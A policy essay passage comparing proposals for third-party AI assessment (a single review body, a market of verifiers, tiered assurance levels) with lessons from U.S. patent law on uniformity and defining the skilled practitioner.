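The most ambitious remedy is to let one body make the final decision. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) lists a single testing organisation and a government body that approves systems before release among current proposals. It also lists audits, independent model certifiers, and embedded evaluators.

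Congress created the Federal Circuit in 1982 to make patent law more uniform. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen report a common criticism that the court pursued uniformity through formal rules and gave too little weight to how people in a field work. In *KSR*, the Supreme Court rejected a rule that required a specific reason to combine earlier inventions. Many judges could apply that rule in the same way, but the Supreme Court thought it gave the wrong answer about the pedal. A single AI review body would likewise be tempted to prefer a checklist that every inspector can complete over the harder question of what a competent tester would have tried. The Center for Democracy and Technology gives a related warning about a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

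Having many verifiers creates a different problem. A Fortune commentary (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act, a US bill, because it would create a market for independent verification outside the AI companies. A market would bring more people into the field, which badly needs them, but it would also let a developer hire several verifiers and publish only the most favourable report. If each verifier has an independent 30 percent chance of approving an inadequate evaluation, a developer that hires three has a 66 percent chance of getting at least one approval. If it has to publish all three reports, the chance that they are all favourable is under 3 percent.

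*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that could withstand deception by the company. Labels like these would stop a developer from presenting a two-day check as a year of scrutiny. Two audits at the same level could still differ in what the auditors thought to try.

A modest review body could deal with much of this without doing the testing. Holbrook and Janis suggest that the patent office may be better placed than the courts to define the skilled person, because it has technical staff and sees applications first. They praise its trial board for a 2021 decision that examined the question thoroughly. Such guidance would not bind the courts, but it could influence them. The AI Office could do the same for Europe by publishing its written findings on the assumed tester, with dangerous details removed, and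 by requiring developers to disclose every outside evaluation they commission. Those findings would not bind American courts either, but they would be useful to a lawyer who had to explain to a jury what a competent red-teamer does.
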